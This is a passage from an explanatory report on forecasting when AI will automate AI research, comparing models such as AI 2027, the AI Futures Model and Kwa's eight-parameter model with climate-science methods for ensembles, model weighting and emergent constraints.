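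### Computing power as a second input

Researchers need computing power to try out their ideas, so a million AI researchers without it might not achieve much. Brundage pointed out that faster hardware speeds up the search for better algorithms because it lets researchers run more experiments.

The simplest way to include this is to replace R^λ with two inputs, research labour L and computing power C:

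growth rate of S = k × L^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

Suppose the exponents still add up to 0.65, with 0.35 for labour and 0.30 for computing power. If AI supplies the labour and the chips stay fixed, only the 0.35 contributes to the feedback. A tenfold rise in S then lowers the growth rate to 0.7 times its earlier value. If the computing power for experiments also rose tenfold, the factor would be 1.4 again. Whether software can take off on its own therefore depends on how much past progress came from researchers and how much from their chips. Because both grew together, their contributions are hard to separate.

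This formula, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, lets enough labour make up for any shortage of computing power. A more general one allows for a bottleneck:

research output = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ (rho) is negative, adding labour without adding computing power can raise output only up to a limit, and vice versa. Starting from equal amounts of each, unlimited labour can at most double output if ρ = −1, or raise it about a hundredfold if ρ = −0.15. The limit disappears as ρ approaches zero. Nobody has observed a laboratory with a hundred times more researchers than its computers can keep busy, so the data provide little evidence about which value to use.

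Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that difficulty fitting AI into existing work could also slow progress, but they still find at least some acceleration plausible.

### What went wrong in the AI 2027 model

The AI Futures Project published its first timelines model in April 2025 with the scenario *AI 2027*. The model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods started from an 80 per cent time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In roughly 40 per cent of the simulations, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last.

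Two months later, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal went through the model and its code. The model's write-up contained almost no equations, so titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, derived one for this curve. With H₀ for the starting horizon, T for the first doubling time and d for the fraction by which each doubling shortens, the horizon after time t is

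H = H₀ × (1 − d·t/T)^(log 2 / log(1 − d))

The exponent is negative, so H becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T/d = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The starting horizon doesn't affect this date, so even a model that could only manage one-nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite horizon after 45 months.

The model also did badly in a hindcast, a test that compares a model's results for a past period with what happened. It implied that AI assistance made AI progress about 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of its authors had estimated a gain of 3 to 30 per cent.

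The most general objection was that METR's data could not determine the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two curves to the 11 data points, each with three adjustable parameters, and they fit about equally well. In 2030, one gave a time horizon of a few months, while the other had already reached infinity. Six curves, each with some argument behind it, gave arrival times for the superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never.

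The forecasters accepted part of this. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, they blame the poor hindcast largely on a bug in the code, and fixing it pushed their median date back by about nine months. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few small ones of the forecasters' own moved the median under Eli Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The forecasters liked the six curves and did not dispute the point.

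The forecasters did defend the accelerating curve, and now think they gave it too little weight. They argue that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential never reaches. They also expect long tasks to depend on a shared set of skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so that doubling the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years should be easier than it sounds. titotal doubts that an infinite horizon means anything, and expects long tasks to be harder for AI because there are fewer examples to learn from. Even if the forecasters are right about infinity, their argument only shows that the curve must steepen at some point. It gives no reason to choose 10 per cent per doubling, or to start in 2025.

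They also disagreed about what such a model is good for. titotal wants strong theory or a good fit to existing data before anyone bases decisions on a model. The forecasters reply that people have to make decisions anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That seems right as long as readers can see which numbers are guesses, which was often difficult in the original write-up. Sarma and colleagues want institutions to examine influential AI models as critically as scientists examine climate models. In this case, a blogger did that work in their spare time, and the forecasters paid a $500 reward.

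### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the old model with a new one, the AI Futures Model. With every parameter at its median value, the date of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five years:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Weaker effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder | About 2 years later |
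| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Computing power for experiments added as an input | About 1 year later |
| Other parameter estimates | About 1 year later |

Part of the two-year change comes from diminishing returns, which the old model had not handled properly. Its approach amounted to setting β to zero in the growth equation, so if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast for ever. With a positive β, the growth rate jumps at first and then falls, because the easier improvements run out sooner.

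The new model takes as inputs the leading AI company's computing power and human staff over time. It measures capability by effective compute, and then repeats the same steps:

1. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The work of human and AI coders adds up to a total amount of coding labour.
2. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run. Each limits the other slightly, as in the formula with a negative ρ.
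3. The model multiplies the number of experiments by research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This gives research effort, R.
4. Research effort raises software efficiency through the growth equation, which raises effective compute, and the cycle starts again.

The forecasters run this many times with different parameter values and record when each simulation reaches certain milestones:

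| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all AI research without people |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice the gap between its best and median researchers |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
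| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

After the Automated Coder, extra coding labour helps less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. The pace then depends mainly on research taste. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, better taste alone can keep accelerating progress when m is greater than β. This is the earlier condition with m in place of λ. With the median parameters, m is less than β, so each doubling of research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the last if only taste improved. In 38 per cent of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

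The model uses trend extrapolation to forecast its first milestone, the Automated Coder. In the original version, the forecasters extended the trend in METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, so the forecast still depended heavily on the shape of that trend. Under Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, the model predicted an Automated Coder in 2029. Assuming purely exponential growth in the time horizon moved the date to 2034, but combining that with a doubling time of about four months, closer to the recent trend, brought it back to 2030.

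The forecasters adjust the model's output to reach their final forecasts. Lifland's settings gave late 2030, which Lifland moved to mid-2032 to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of training data. Lifland's 10th to 90th percentile range was mid-2027 to 2085. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80 per cent horizon required of an Automated Coder from three years to one after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

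The forecasters now give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, because it was never clear which time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a simple extrapolation in which uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

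The starting value is very uncertain. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but people may overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study measured uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would add 23 months.

In the same update, the forecasters predicted a somewhat slower AI takeoff because they included the time it takes to train a new model with improved algorithms. They also made their dates conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, which makes the dates projections in the climate scientists' sense.

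### A version with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. The one that sets how quickly time-horizon doublings get easier can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026). Kwa doesn't think anyone can measure time horizons well enough to determine that parameter. His model has eight parameters and uses neither time horizons nor a separate measure of research taste.

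It consists of two equations. The first is the growth equation with two inputs, multiplied through by S:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

Here L is the number of human researchers and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Kwa assumes that AI does those tasks fast enough that they never delay the research, and that people work only on the rest. Each remaining task then gets twice as much human labour if AI does half the tasks, and a hundred times as much if it does 99 per cent.

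The second equation relates automation to effective compute, C × S:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

The function σ is the S-shaped curve that METR also uses for time horizons. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises from there. The share f approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it.

Kwa based the parameter ranges on other models and on asking around, and calls them educated guesses. Kwa assumes that at the start of 2026, AI could do 25 to 50 per cent of research tasks and software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. In the model, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029, then grows by 10 per cent a year.

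Values from the middle of these ranges, with f starting at 37.5 per cent and 1/v at 2.85, show roughly where the forecast comes from. In the second equation, f depends on effective compute through its log-odds, log(f/(1 − f)). For f to reach 99 per cent, the log-odds have to rise by 5.1, from −0.5 to 4.6. The logarithm of effective compute therefore has to rise by 5.1 × 2.85 ≈ 14.6, which means effective compute has to grow by a factor of about 2 million. At first it grows 2.6 × 5 = 13-fold a year, which adds 2.56 to its logarithm annually. At that pace, f would reach 99 per cent after 5.7 years, in the autumn of 2031. In the full model, growth in computing power slows after 2029 and software growth also tails off, and Kwa's median for 99 per cent automation is 2032.

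The feedback in this model is too weak to cause a software intelligence explosion. From the second equation, 1/(1 − f) equals 1 + (C × S/E)^v, so the labour available for each remaining task rises no faster than S^v. The exponent that decides whether growth speeds up is therefore at most αv − β. At the top of Kwa's ranges, α is 0.35 and v is 0.67, so αv is at most 0.23, while β is at least 0.3. The exponent is therefore negative, and with fixed chips and staff, progress would always slow down. Even so, in most of METR's simulations, software becomes 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient by 2035, and research output rises 300 to 3,000 times higher. Very fast progress over the next decade therefore doesn't require r to be above 1, provided that computing power keeps growing.

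Kwa deliberately made several conservative assumptions, including that AI never automates all research. The Cobb-Douglas formula instead favours faster progress, because it removes the bottleneck on computing power, but Kwa found that this matters little over the period in question. The results depend most on β and v. How credit is divided between labour and computing power hardly changes the date, because both grow quickly.

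Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. A stall would mean that growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, with no breakthrough in design and no new way to turn spending into better models. Testing the model on the years before 2026 would help show whether that confidence is justified, but Kwa doubts this is feasible because the model's main effect is AI automating research, and AI did very little of that before 2025.

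## The case for combining many models, and how climate science weights them

Kwa's simple model and the much larger AI Futures Model forecast different milestones, but both gave dates close to 2032, so they roughly agree on when AI will transform AI research. Their agreement is reassuring only if the two models could have gone wrong in different ways. Climate scientists have studied this problem for decades, because they have dozens of models and cannot yet check a projection for 2090.

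The basic reason to combine models is that their errors partly cancel out. Suppose that each of n models has a typical error s, and that the errors of any two models have a correlation c. The average of the models then has an error variance of

s² × (c + (1 − c)/n)

If the errors are independent, c is 0, and averaging 33 models that are each typically off by 1 °C reduces the error to 0.17 °C. If c is 0.5, the average is off by 0.72 °C, and even an unlimited number of models would only reduce that to 0.71 °C, the same as two independent models. The more the models share the same mistakes, the less it helps to add another.

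### Three kinds of ensemble

An ensemble is a set of model runs, or of different models, that scientists use together. To build an initial-condition ensemble, they run one model many times with the same emissions but slightly different starting states. The runs differ only because of internal variability, so their spread measures it. The IPCC, for example, shows 50 runs of the Canadian model CanESM5 alongside simulations from 39 different models. Li, Zwiers and Zhang (2025), in *Should we think of observationally constrained multidecade climate projections as predictions?*, treat the spread among runs of one model as the minimum uncertainty, which would remain even if scientists knew exactly how the climate responds to emissions.

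To build a perturbed-parameter ensemble, scientists run one model many times with the same equations but different parameter values. A global model can't simulate every cloud, for instance, so it uses simplified formulas with adjustable parameters. The ensemble shows how much uncertainty about those parameters affects the results, but it can't show the effect of a process the model leaves out. An Oxford University project that began in 2003 runs such ensembles on volunteers' home computers.

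A multi-model ensemble combines models from research groups that have made different choices about what to include and how to represent it. It samples structural uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the equations. The best-known example is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres run the same experiments with the same scenarios and share the results. Its sixth phase, CMIP6, supplied the models for the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report in 2021. More than 30 centres are expected to contribute to CMIP7, according to Carbon Brief's *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*. Its first scenario runs took place in spring 2026 (Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026)).

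The ranges that AI forecasters publish mostly come from the equivalent of a perturbed-parameter ensemble. Kwa's equations rule out a software intelligence explosion across all of Kwa's parameter ranges, but progress keeps accelerating in some simulations of the AI Futures Model. Kwa's range alone does not show that this result depends on the choice of equations. The equations also include no randomness, so the range does not account for a lucky discovery or a delayed data centre.

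### Why equal votes are disputed

The IPCC used to rely mainly on the plain average and spread of the CMIP models. Climate scientists call this "model democracy" because every model counts equally. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), an article by several climate scientists, says this approach gave reasonable estimates of uncertainty for earlier generations of models, whose range agreed with other evidence. Researchers had criticised the practice for years but hadn't found an alternative that worked better in general.

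One criticism of combining models is that they are not independent. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance* that modelling groups share ideas, code and whole components. In CMIP6, the MPI-ESM, AWI-CM and NESM3 model families use the same atmospheric component, and the two versions of CanESM5 are about as similar as two runs of a single model. CMIP accepts as many models as it can get, so an average that weights them equally counts a popular component several times.

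Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from similarity and give more weight to models near the average, because they take agreement as a sign of reliability. This is reasonable if the groups reached the same result independently, but their agreement is little extra evidence if they copied the same code.

The other criticism is that some models reproduce the observed climate much better than others. Weighting all models equally ignores this information, although using it requires deciding which observations are relevant to the question.

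### A formula for performance and independence

Reto Knutti, Benjamin Sanderson and others developed a weighting that deals with both criticisms, and Brunner and colleagues applied an updated version to CMIP6. The weight of model i is

w_i ∝ exp(−(D_i/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−(S_ij/σ_S)²))

D_i is the distance between model i's output and the observations, and S_ij is the distance between the outputs of models i and j. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide each weight by the sum of all the weights so that they add up to 1.

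The numerator measures performance. It is 1 for a model that matches the observations exactly, 0.37 for a model at distance σ_D, and 0.02 for one twice as far away. The denominator counts the model itself plus its near-copies. An exact copy adds 1, and a very different model adds almost nothing.

Suppose models A, B and C fit the observations equally well, A and B are exact copies, and C is very different from both. The numerators are equal and can be left out. The denominator is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 for A and for B, and 1 for C, which gives raw weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Dividing these by their sum, 2, gives final weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Together, the copies get the weight that one of them would have had alone. If A and B project 5 °C of warming and C projects 3 °C, the weighted average is 4 °C, compared with 4.3 °C under equal weights.

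Related models are usually not exact copies. If the distance between A and B equals σ_S, each adds only 0.37 to the other's denominator. A and B then each get a final weight of 0.297, and the third model gets 0.406.

The results therefore depend on the two σ values. The independence part of the formula has no effect if σ_S is very small, because all models then count as unrelated, or if it is very large, because they all count as copies. Brunner and colleagues chose σ_S by looking at several runs of the same model, which should count as copies.

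A small σ_D gives nearly all the weight to a few models and can make the range far too narrow. To avoid this, the researchers used a "perfect model" test. They treated one model as the real world, weighted the others by how well they matched its past, and checked whether its future fell within the 10th to 90th percentile range of the weighted projections. They repeated this with each model in turn, then chose the smallest σ_D for which the range contained that model's future 80 per cent of the time, as it should.

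### What the weights did to the projections

Brunner and colleagues used 129 runs from 33 CMIP6 models. They compared each model with observations from 1980 to 2014 on five measures: the warming trend, the geographical patterns of temperature and air pressure, and the year-to-year variability of both.

The warming trend was the measure most closely related to future warming, but also the one most affected by chance. Trends differed about as much between runs of the same model as between different models. The weighting scheme therefore gave the trend half the weight and divided the other half among the remaining measures. This combination did well in tests and reduced the risk of making projections worse.

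The best model received about four times its equal share of the weight, while the three worst received less than a twentieth of theirs. Under a scenario of very high emissions, the weighting lowered the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 from 4.1 to 3.7 °C. It also narrowed the likely range, which should contain the outcome with 66 per cent probability, by 13 per cent, to 3.1–4.6 °C. Under a scenario of strong emission cuts, it lowered the average by only 0.1 °C, to 1 °C.

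The researchers also tested the independence part by adding a run of an existing model as if it were a new one. MIROC6, which has no close relatives in CMIP6, lost almost half its weight when its own run was added, while MPI-ESM1-2-HR, which has several, lost only about 20 per cent. The difference follows from the formula, because a model whose denominator is already 4 loses only a fifth of its raw weight when a copy raises the denominator to 5.

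A harder test used 27 models from the previous generation, CMIP5, as stand-ins for the real world. For the typical stand-in, weighting improved the forecast by 12 to 22 per cent, depending on the scenario and period, on a score that compares the whole range of projections with the outcome. In about 15 per cent of cases, weighting made the forecast worse, by up to about 25 per cent. The worst case was MIROC-ESM. The formula favoured models with less warming based on MIROC-ESM's past, but MIROC-ESM then warmed more than the unweighted average. A model's match with the past is therefore useful but sometimes misleading evidence about its future.

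### The hot-model problem

Brunner and colleagues' weights lowered the projected warming because many of the models with the strongest warming fitted the past badly. These "hot models" have a high equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Carbon Brief reports that 18 per cent of CMIP6 models had a sensitivity above 5 °C and 27 per cent were more sensitive than any CMIP5 model. The IPCC's likely range for sensitivity, which also draws on past climates and physical reasoning, is 2.5 to 4 °C. The average CMIP6 model has warmed about 25 per cent faster than the Earth over the past 55 years, according to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*.

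For its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC stopped using the simple average of models to project global temperature. It averaged the results of three studies that had used observed temperatures to narrow the CMIP6 projections, then combined this average with the output of an emulator, a simple and fast climate model, set to the best estimate of climate sensitivity. The resulting "assessed warming" for 2100 was 0.2 to 0.7 °C below the CMIP6 average, depending on the scenario.

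This solved the problem only for global figures. Researchers studying rainfall or regional heatwaves still needed the full models, and many kept using the plain average. *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, urged them to follow the IPCC's example.

Scientists writing in Carbon Brief suggest a simple filter based on the transient climate response, which is the warming at the moment when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 per cent a year. Keeping only models with a response between 1.4 and 2.2 °C reproduces the IPCC's global projections, but it discards 40 per cent of the models, including some that may be good at other things. For example, the risk of drought in the North American Southwest has little to do with a model's sensitivity.

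They also suggest keeping every model by asking what the world looks like at 2 °C of warming, whenever a model reaches it, and then estimating separately when that will happen. Hot models remain useful for studying the worst cases, since the chance of a sensitivity above 5 °C is still greater than 5 per cent.

The case against the hot models has since weakened. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) find in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* that natural variability held down the observed warming in recent decades, so earlier studies judged the models against an unusually cool record. They put the transient response at 1.9 to 2.6 °C, compared with the IPCC's 1.2 to 2.4 °C. The effect was strongest from 1981 to 2014, the period used in earlier studies, a coincidence Gyuleva called "really bad luck" in Aris (2026), *The world is on track to warm 25% more*.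 Brunner and colleagues used almost exactly the same period, so natural variability may explain part of their reduction from 4.1 to 3.7 °C.

Other researchers still agree with the IPCC. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, included data up to 2024 and estimated 1.81 °C, with a range of 1.28 to 2.33 °C. Both teams fitted a relation between past and future warming across many models, a method with its own assumptions. The dispute matters for weighting models of AI progress because climate scientists have decades of measurements and still disagree about which models the measurements support.

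### An ensemble of AI forecasts

The models and extrapolations described so far could form an ensemble of about ten members. Many of them have data, equations or assumptions in common:

| Model or extrapolation | What it shares with others |
|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Comparison with the human brain |
| Davidson's compute-centric model, 2023 | Comparison with the human brain; growth equation for software |
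| GATE, 2025 | Epoch AI's data; a method similar to Davidson's |
| Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion | Epoch AI's estimates of software progress; growth equation |
| METR's trend | METR's time horizons |
| Ho and colleagues' trend in ability | Epoch AI's benchmark data; METR's time horizons for the conversion to task length |
| *AI 2027* timelines model | METR's time horizons |
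| AI Futures Model, original version | METR's time horizons; growth equation |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | METR's time horizons; growth equation |
| Kwa's eight-parameter model | Growth equation; parameter ranges based partly on other models |

At least seven of the ten use data from METR or Epoch AI, and five use METR's time horizons. An error in those time horizons would move all five in the same direction. For example, when METR changed its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth. With the new estimate, a milestone that is 3.4 doublings away would arrive in about 15 months instead of 18. Every forecast that extends this trend would shorten by the same proportion, so comparing the forecasts would not show which set of tasks was better.

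If the five were exact copies, the formula would give each of them one-fifth of a full weight. Alongside one unrelated model of equal quality, they would have half of the total weight, compared with five-sixths under equal weighting. But they are not exact copies. METR's trend and the AI Futures Model start from the same measurements, but only the AI Futures Model forecasts slower progress when growth in computing power slows.

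It would be hard to measure how closely AI forecasting models are related in the way Brunner and colleagues did for climate models. A climate model produces maps of temperature and pressure with thousands of values, and shared code leaves recognisable patterns in them. An AI forecast may consist of a single date, and two unrelated models can easily give the same one. AI forecasters would have to compare the models' data and equations instead, and could then give each family of models equal weight. Gyuleva and colleagues weight climate models by family in this way, although their results hardly change without it.

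Common authorship is a poor guide to how similar two models are. Kwa also helped write METR's original paper, but the eight-parameter model does not use time horizons. In CMIP6, MIROC6 and MIROC-ES2L come from the same centre but behave so differently that adding a copy of one did not change the other's weight.

Performance is even harder to score. The first *AI 2027* model failed its hindcast, so a performance-based weighting would have given it less weight. However, most models of AI progress have never been tested this way, and one that matched the years before 2025 perfectly could still be wrong about automation, which had barely begun. Brunner and colleagues make the same point about climate models, where a measure of performance improves the weights only if it is relevant to the projected quantity.

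In AI, the models that could now be given less weight include those that predict slower progress, such as Davidson's 2023 model with its original inputs. But the lesson of 1981 to 2014 applies here too. METR's trend since 2024 covers less than two years in the January 2026 estimate, so giving more weight to models that match it might favour those that fit a temporary spurt.

The models also predict different milestones, such as an Automated Coder, 99 per cent automation of research or artificial general intelligence, and use different assumptions about investment, so an average of their dates would have no clear meaning. A proper ensemble would need common questions and inputs, as CMIP has. Until then, forecasters could borrow the idea of warming levels and compare what the models predict after a given milestone, for instance how long it takes to get from an Automated Coder to a Superhuman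 AI Researcher. Those predictions may be similar even if the models' dates for the first milestone are ten years apart.

### Weights by judgement

AI forecasters have no record of their models' past performance, so they have chosen weights by judgement. Cotra's biological anchors report combined several estimates of the computation needed to train a transformative AI. Cotra gave a total of 65 per cent to three estimates based on training a neural network comparable to the brain, 5 per cent to one based on the computation a brain performs while growing up, 10 per cent to one based on the size of the genome, and 10 per cent to one based on the computation performed by evolution. The remaining 10 per cent covered the possibility that all of these estimates were too low.

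Epoch AI's *Literature Review of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Timelines* (2023) went further by comparing models from different authors. Epoch AI staff members weighted each model by how much they trusted it. Among models that reason about how AI works, they rated Cotra's highest, with a median in the early 2050s. Among those that rely on general patterns, such as how often ambitious research goals succeed, they preferred an earlier model by Davidson, with a median after 2100.

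The choice of weights therefore mattered far more than it does for climate models. Brunner and colleagues' weights changed the average warming by about a tenth, whereas moving weight between the two models that Epoch AI's staff liked best could change the forecast date by decades. The weights also could not be tested on past cases. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of forecasts that have come due as one of the field's main weaknesses. Lifland also applied a kind of weighting when he adjusted the AI Futures Model's result to account for causes that the model leaves out.

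### Can a small group of related models show the real uncertainty?

Critics can object that an ensemble would do harm because readers would mistake its narrow range for knowledge. If the errors of ten models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces error less than averaging two independent models would. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI forecasts. Weighting also can't correct a mistake that every model makes, since it only changes how much each existing model counts.

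Climate science has examples of such mistakes. Gyuleva and colleagues report that models simulate an El Niño-like warming pattern in the Pacific, while the observed pattern has looked more like La Niña. If the models share an error that causes this mismatch, using past warming to choose among them may give the wrong answer. Gyuleva and colleagues also cite a finding that the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy it absorbs and the energy it gives off, is rising twice as fast as models project.

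The same could happen with AI. Most of the recent models assume that effective compute, or a trend in benchmark scores, is a good guide to what AI can do. If it is a poor guide, they are all wrong for the same reason. Sarma and colleagues see the shift of surveys, prediction markets and compute-centric models towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because the methods are independent, but they warn that all of them have significant limitations. The methods are probably only partly independent, since survey respondents and prediction-market traders can read the same METR charts as the modellers.

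The usual reply is that a single model has all of these problems and makes them harder to see. Comparing Kwa's model with the AI Futures Model at least shows that they disagree. Forecasters can also treat an ensemble's spread as the minimum uncertainty and widen it. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report rated the range containing 90 per cent of the CMIP5 projections for global temperature as only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66 per cent, to allow for errors that the models might share.

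That reply works for an ensemble whose developers say how much they have widened the range and why. But widening the range doesn't make the models more diverse. To do that, Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers who study complex systems. A historian's model of how earlier technologies spread might fit METR's data worse than the AI Futures Model, but it could still deserve full weight under the independence part of the formula because its mistakes would probably be different.

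## Emergent constraints: using present observations to narrow long-range projections

Adding more varied models to an ensemble represents the uncertainty more accurately, but usually widens the range of forecasts. Climate scientists try to narrow that range by looking for patterns across the models. For example, if models that simulate higher values of some quantity we can measure today also project more warming, then measuring that quantity in the real world helps researchers judge which projections are realistic. Scientists call such a pattern an emergent constraint because it emerges only when they compare many models.

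The method has four steps:

1. For each model, record a quantity x that people can observe now and the future quantity y that they want to know.
2. Fit a straight line through the models, y = a + bx.
3. Measure x in the real world and insert it into the equation.
4. Carry the errors through to the result.

There are two sources of error. The measurement of x has an error σ_x, which the slope of the line multiplies by b. The models also scatter around the line, with a typical distance of σ_res. If the two errors are independent, then

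variance of y = b² × σ_x² + σ_res²

Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, use a fuller version, because a limited number of models can't determine the line exactly. With M models whose average x is x̄, they multiply σ_res² by

1 + 1/M + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x_m − x̄)²

The last term grows as the observation moves away from the average model, so an observation at the edge of the ensemble gives a less certain forecast.

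### Snow in spring and snow in a warmer century

The best-known successful emergent constraint is on snow albedo feedback, in which warming melts snow and exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and causes more warming. In *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*, Hall and Qu (2006) measured the strength of this feedback in 17 climate models as the drop in the reflectivity of northern land per degree of warming. The strongest feedback was about three times the weakest, and the models did not cluster around any central value.

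Nobody has a century of measurements to test these figures against, but snow also melts every spring. Hall and Qu took the change in reflectivity per degree of warming between April and May as x, and the same ratio for warming between the 20th and 22nd centuries as y. Across the models, x accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in y. The slope was close to 1, so a model's spring value was itself a good forecast of its long-term value.

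Satellites had recorded nearly 20 springs by then. Three models had a feedback very close to the observed range, eleven had one that was too weak, and three had one that was too strong by at most 20 per cent. The satellites measured reflectivity in only one band of visible light, which adds an error that is hard to quantify. But the models with the weakest feedback could be right only if the satellite figure for the change from April to May were twice the true one.

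The relation makes physical sense because snow cover adjusts quickly to temperature, so it retreats in much the same way whether the warming comes from the season or from greenhouse gases. Hall and Qu also found signs that the models differed because their developers had assumed different reflectivities for deep snow, an error they can find and fix. Fletcher, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Using models and satellite observations to evaluate the strength of snow albedo*, likewise describe the seasonal cycle as a good predictor of the feedback under climate change.

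### Climate sensitivity from yearly fluctuations

It is more ambitious to predict the warming of the whole planet from one observable. In 2018, Peter Cox and colleagues tried to infer equilibrium climate sensitivity from the way global temperature fluctuates from year to year. They started from a simple model that treats the climate as a single store of heat, which random weather warms and cools:

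C × dT/dt = −λT + noise

Here T is the departure from the normal temperature, C is the heat capacity, and λ is the extra heat the planet loses for each degree of warming. A small λ means high sensitivity, because sensitivity is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide divided by λ. A small λ also makes random fluctuations larger and longer-lasting. Cox and colleagues combined their size and persistence in one measure:

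Ψ = σ_T / √(−log α₁)

In this formula, σ_T is the standard deviation of yearly temperatures and α₁ is the correlation between one year and the next. In the simple model, σ_T is proportional to 1/√(λC) and −log α₁ equals λ/C. The heat capacity C therefore cancels, and Ψ is proportional to 1/λ, and so to sensitivity, as long as the random heating is about equally strong in all the models.

Cox and colleagues used this relation and the temperature record to estimate a climate sensitivity of 2.8 °C, with a 66 per cent range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C. Critics questioned how much the result depended on choices in the analysis, and one group showed that the linear relation fails when the simple model includes a deep ocean.

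Schlund and colleagues then repeated the calculation with two generations of full climate models. Ψ accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in sensitivity in CMIP5, the older generation, but only 1 per cent in CMIP6. A line through the CMIP6 models is almost flat, so any observed value of Ψ leads to nearly the same forecast, and measuring it doesn't help narrow the range. In *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*, Williamson, Cox and colleagues (2024) investigate why the constraint works for CMIP5 but not for CMIP6.

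### What happened in the next generation of models

The Cox constraint was one of 11 that Schlund and colleagues tested. Nobody had used CMIP6 models to derive any of them, so the new generation was a fair test. Five of the 11 show how much the results varied:

| What scientists observe | Variation in sensitivity explained, CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly temperature fluctuations (Cox) | 31% | 1% |
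| Response of low tropical clouds' reflectivity to sea temperature | 38% | 12% |
| Cloud cover in the tropics compared with southern mid-latitudes | 38% | 18% |
| Errors in rainfall over the south-eastern Pacific | 33% | Less than 1% |
| Seasonal response of low ocean clouds to sea temperature | 5% | 62% |

On average, the 66 per cent ranges for sensitivity were 51 per cent wider in CMIP6 than in CMIP5. Eight of the 11 constraints were statistically significant (p < 0.05) in CMIP5, but only five were in CMIP6. Chance alone would make about one in 20 significant, so five out of 11 suggests that some of the relations are real. The slope of one constraint, based on the vertical profile of humidity, changed sign.

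The constraint in the last row of the table got much stronger, but this is not entirely reassuring because its strength depended heavily on which models were in the ensemble. The relation was good in the smaller set of models where it was first found. When Schlund and colleagues added 11 more models from CMIP5, the share of variation it explained fell from 38 to 5 per cent. It then rose to 62 per cent in CMIP6.

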